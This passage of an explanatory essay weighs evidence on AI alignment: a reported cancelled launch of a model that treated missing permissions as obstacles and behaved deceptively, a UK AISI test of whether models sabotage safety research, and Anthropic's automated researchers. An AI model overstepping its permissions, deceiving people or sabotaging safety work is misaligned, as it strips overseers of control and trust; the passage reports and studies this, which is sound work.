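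The same model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes it as better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the job is done. This may not be a coincidence, because a model rewarded for pushing through obstacles may come to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it persist.

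The case is good evidence that a newer, more capable model can behave worse even when its developer tries to prevent it. It doesn't show that the added capability was the cause, and OpenAI is still investigating. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If a retrained version stays within its limits and is just as good at complex tasks, the earlier training was probably at fault. If it has to become less capable to stay within them, Jain's trade-off will look more serious.

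### Evidence of good conduct

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed cases. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model with a bad goal might sabotage such research to protect that goal from correction. But a model might also refrain because it suspects it is being tested, or because it never considers sabotage.

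Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, had mitigated all ten of their target failures. This was a benefit of capability, since a weaker system could not have done the work. But people chose the failures and decided what would count as fixing them, and the systems could have done the same work without caring about anyone the repairs would protect.
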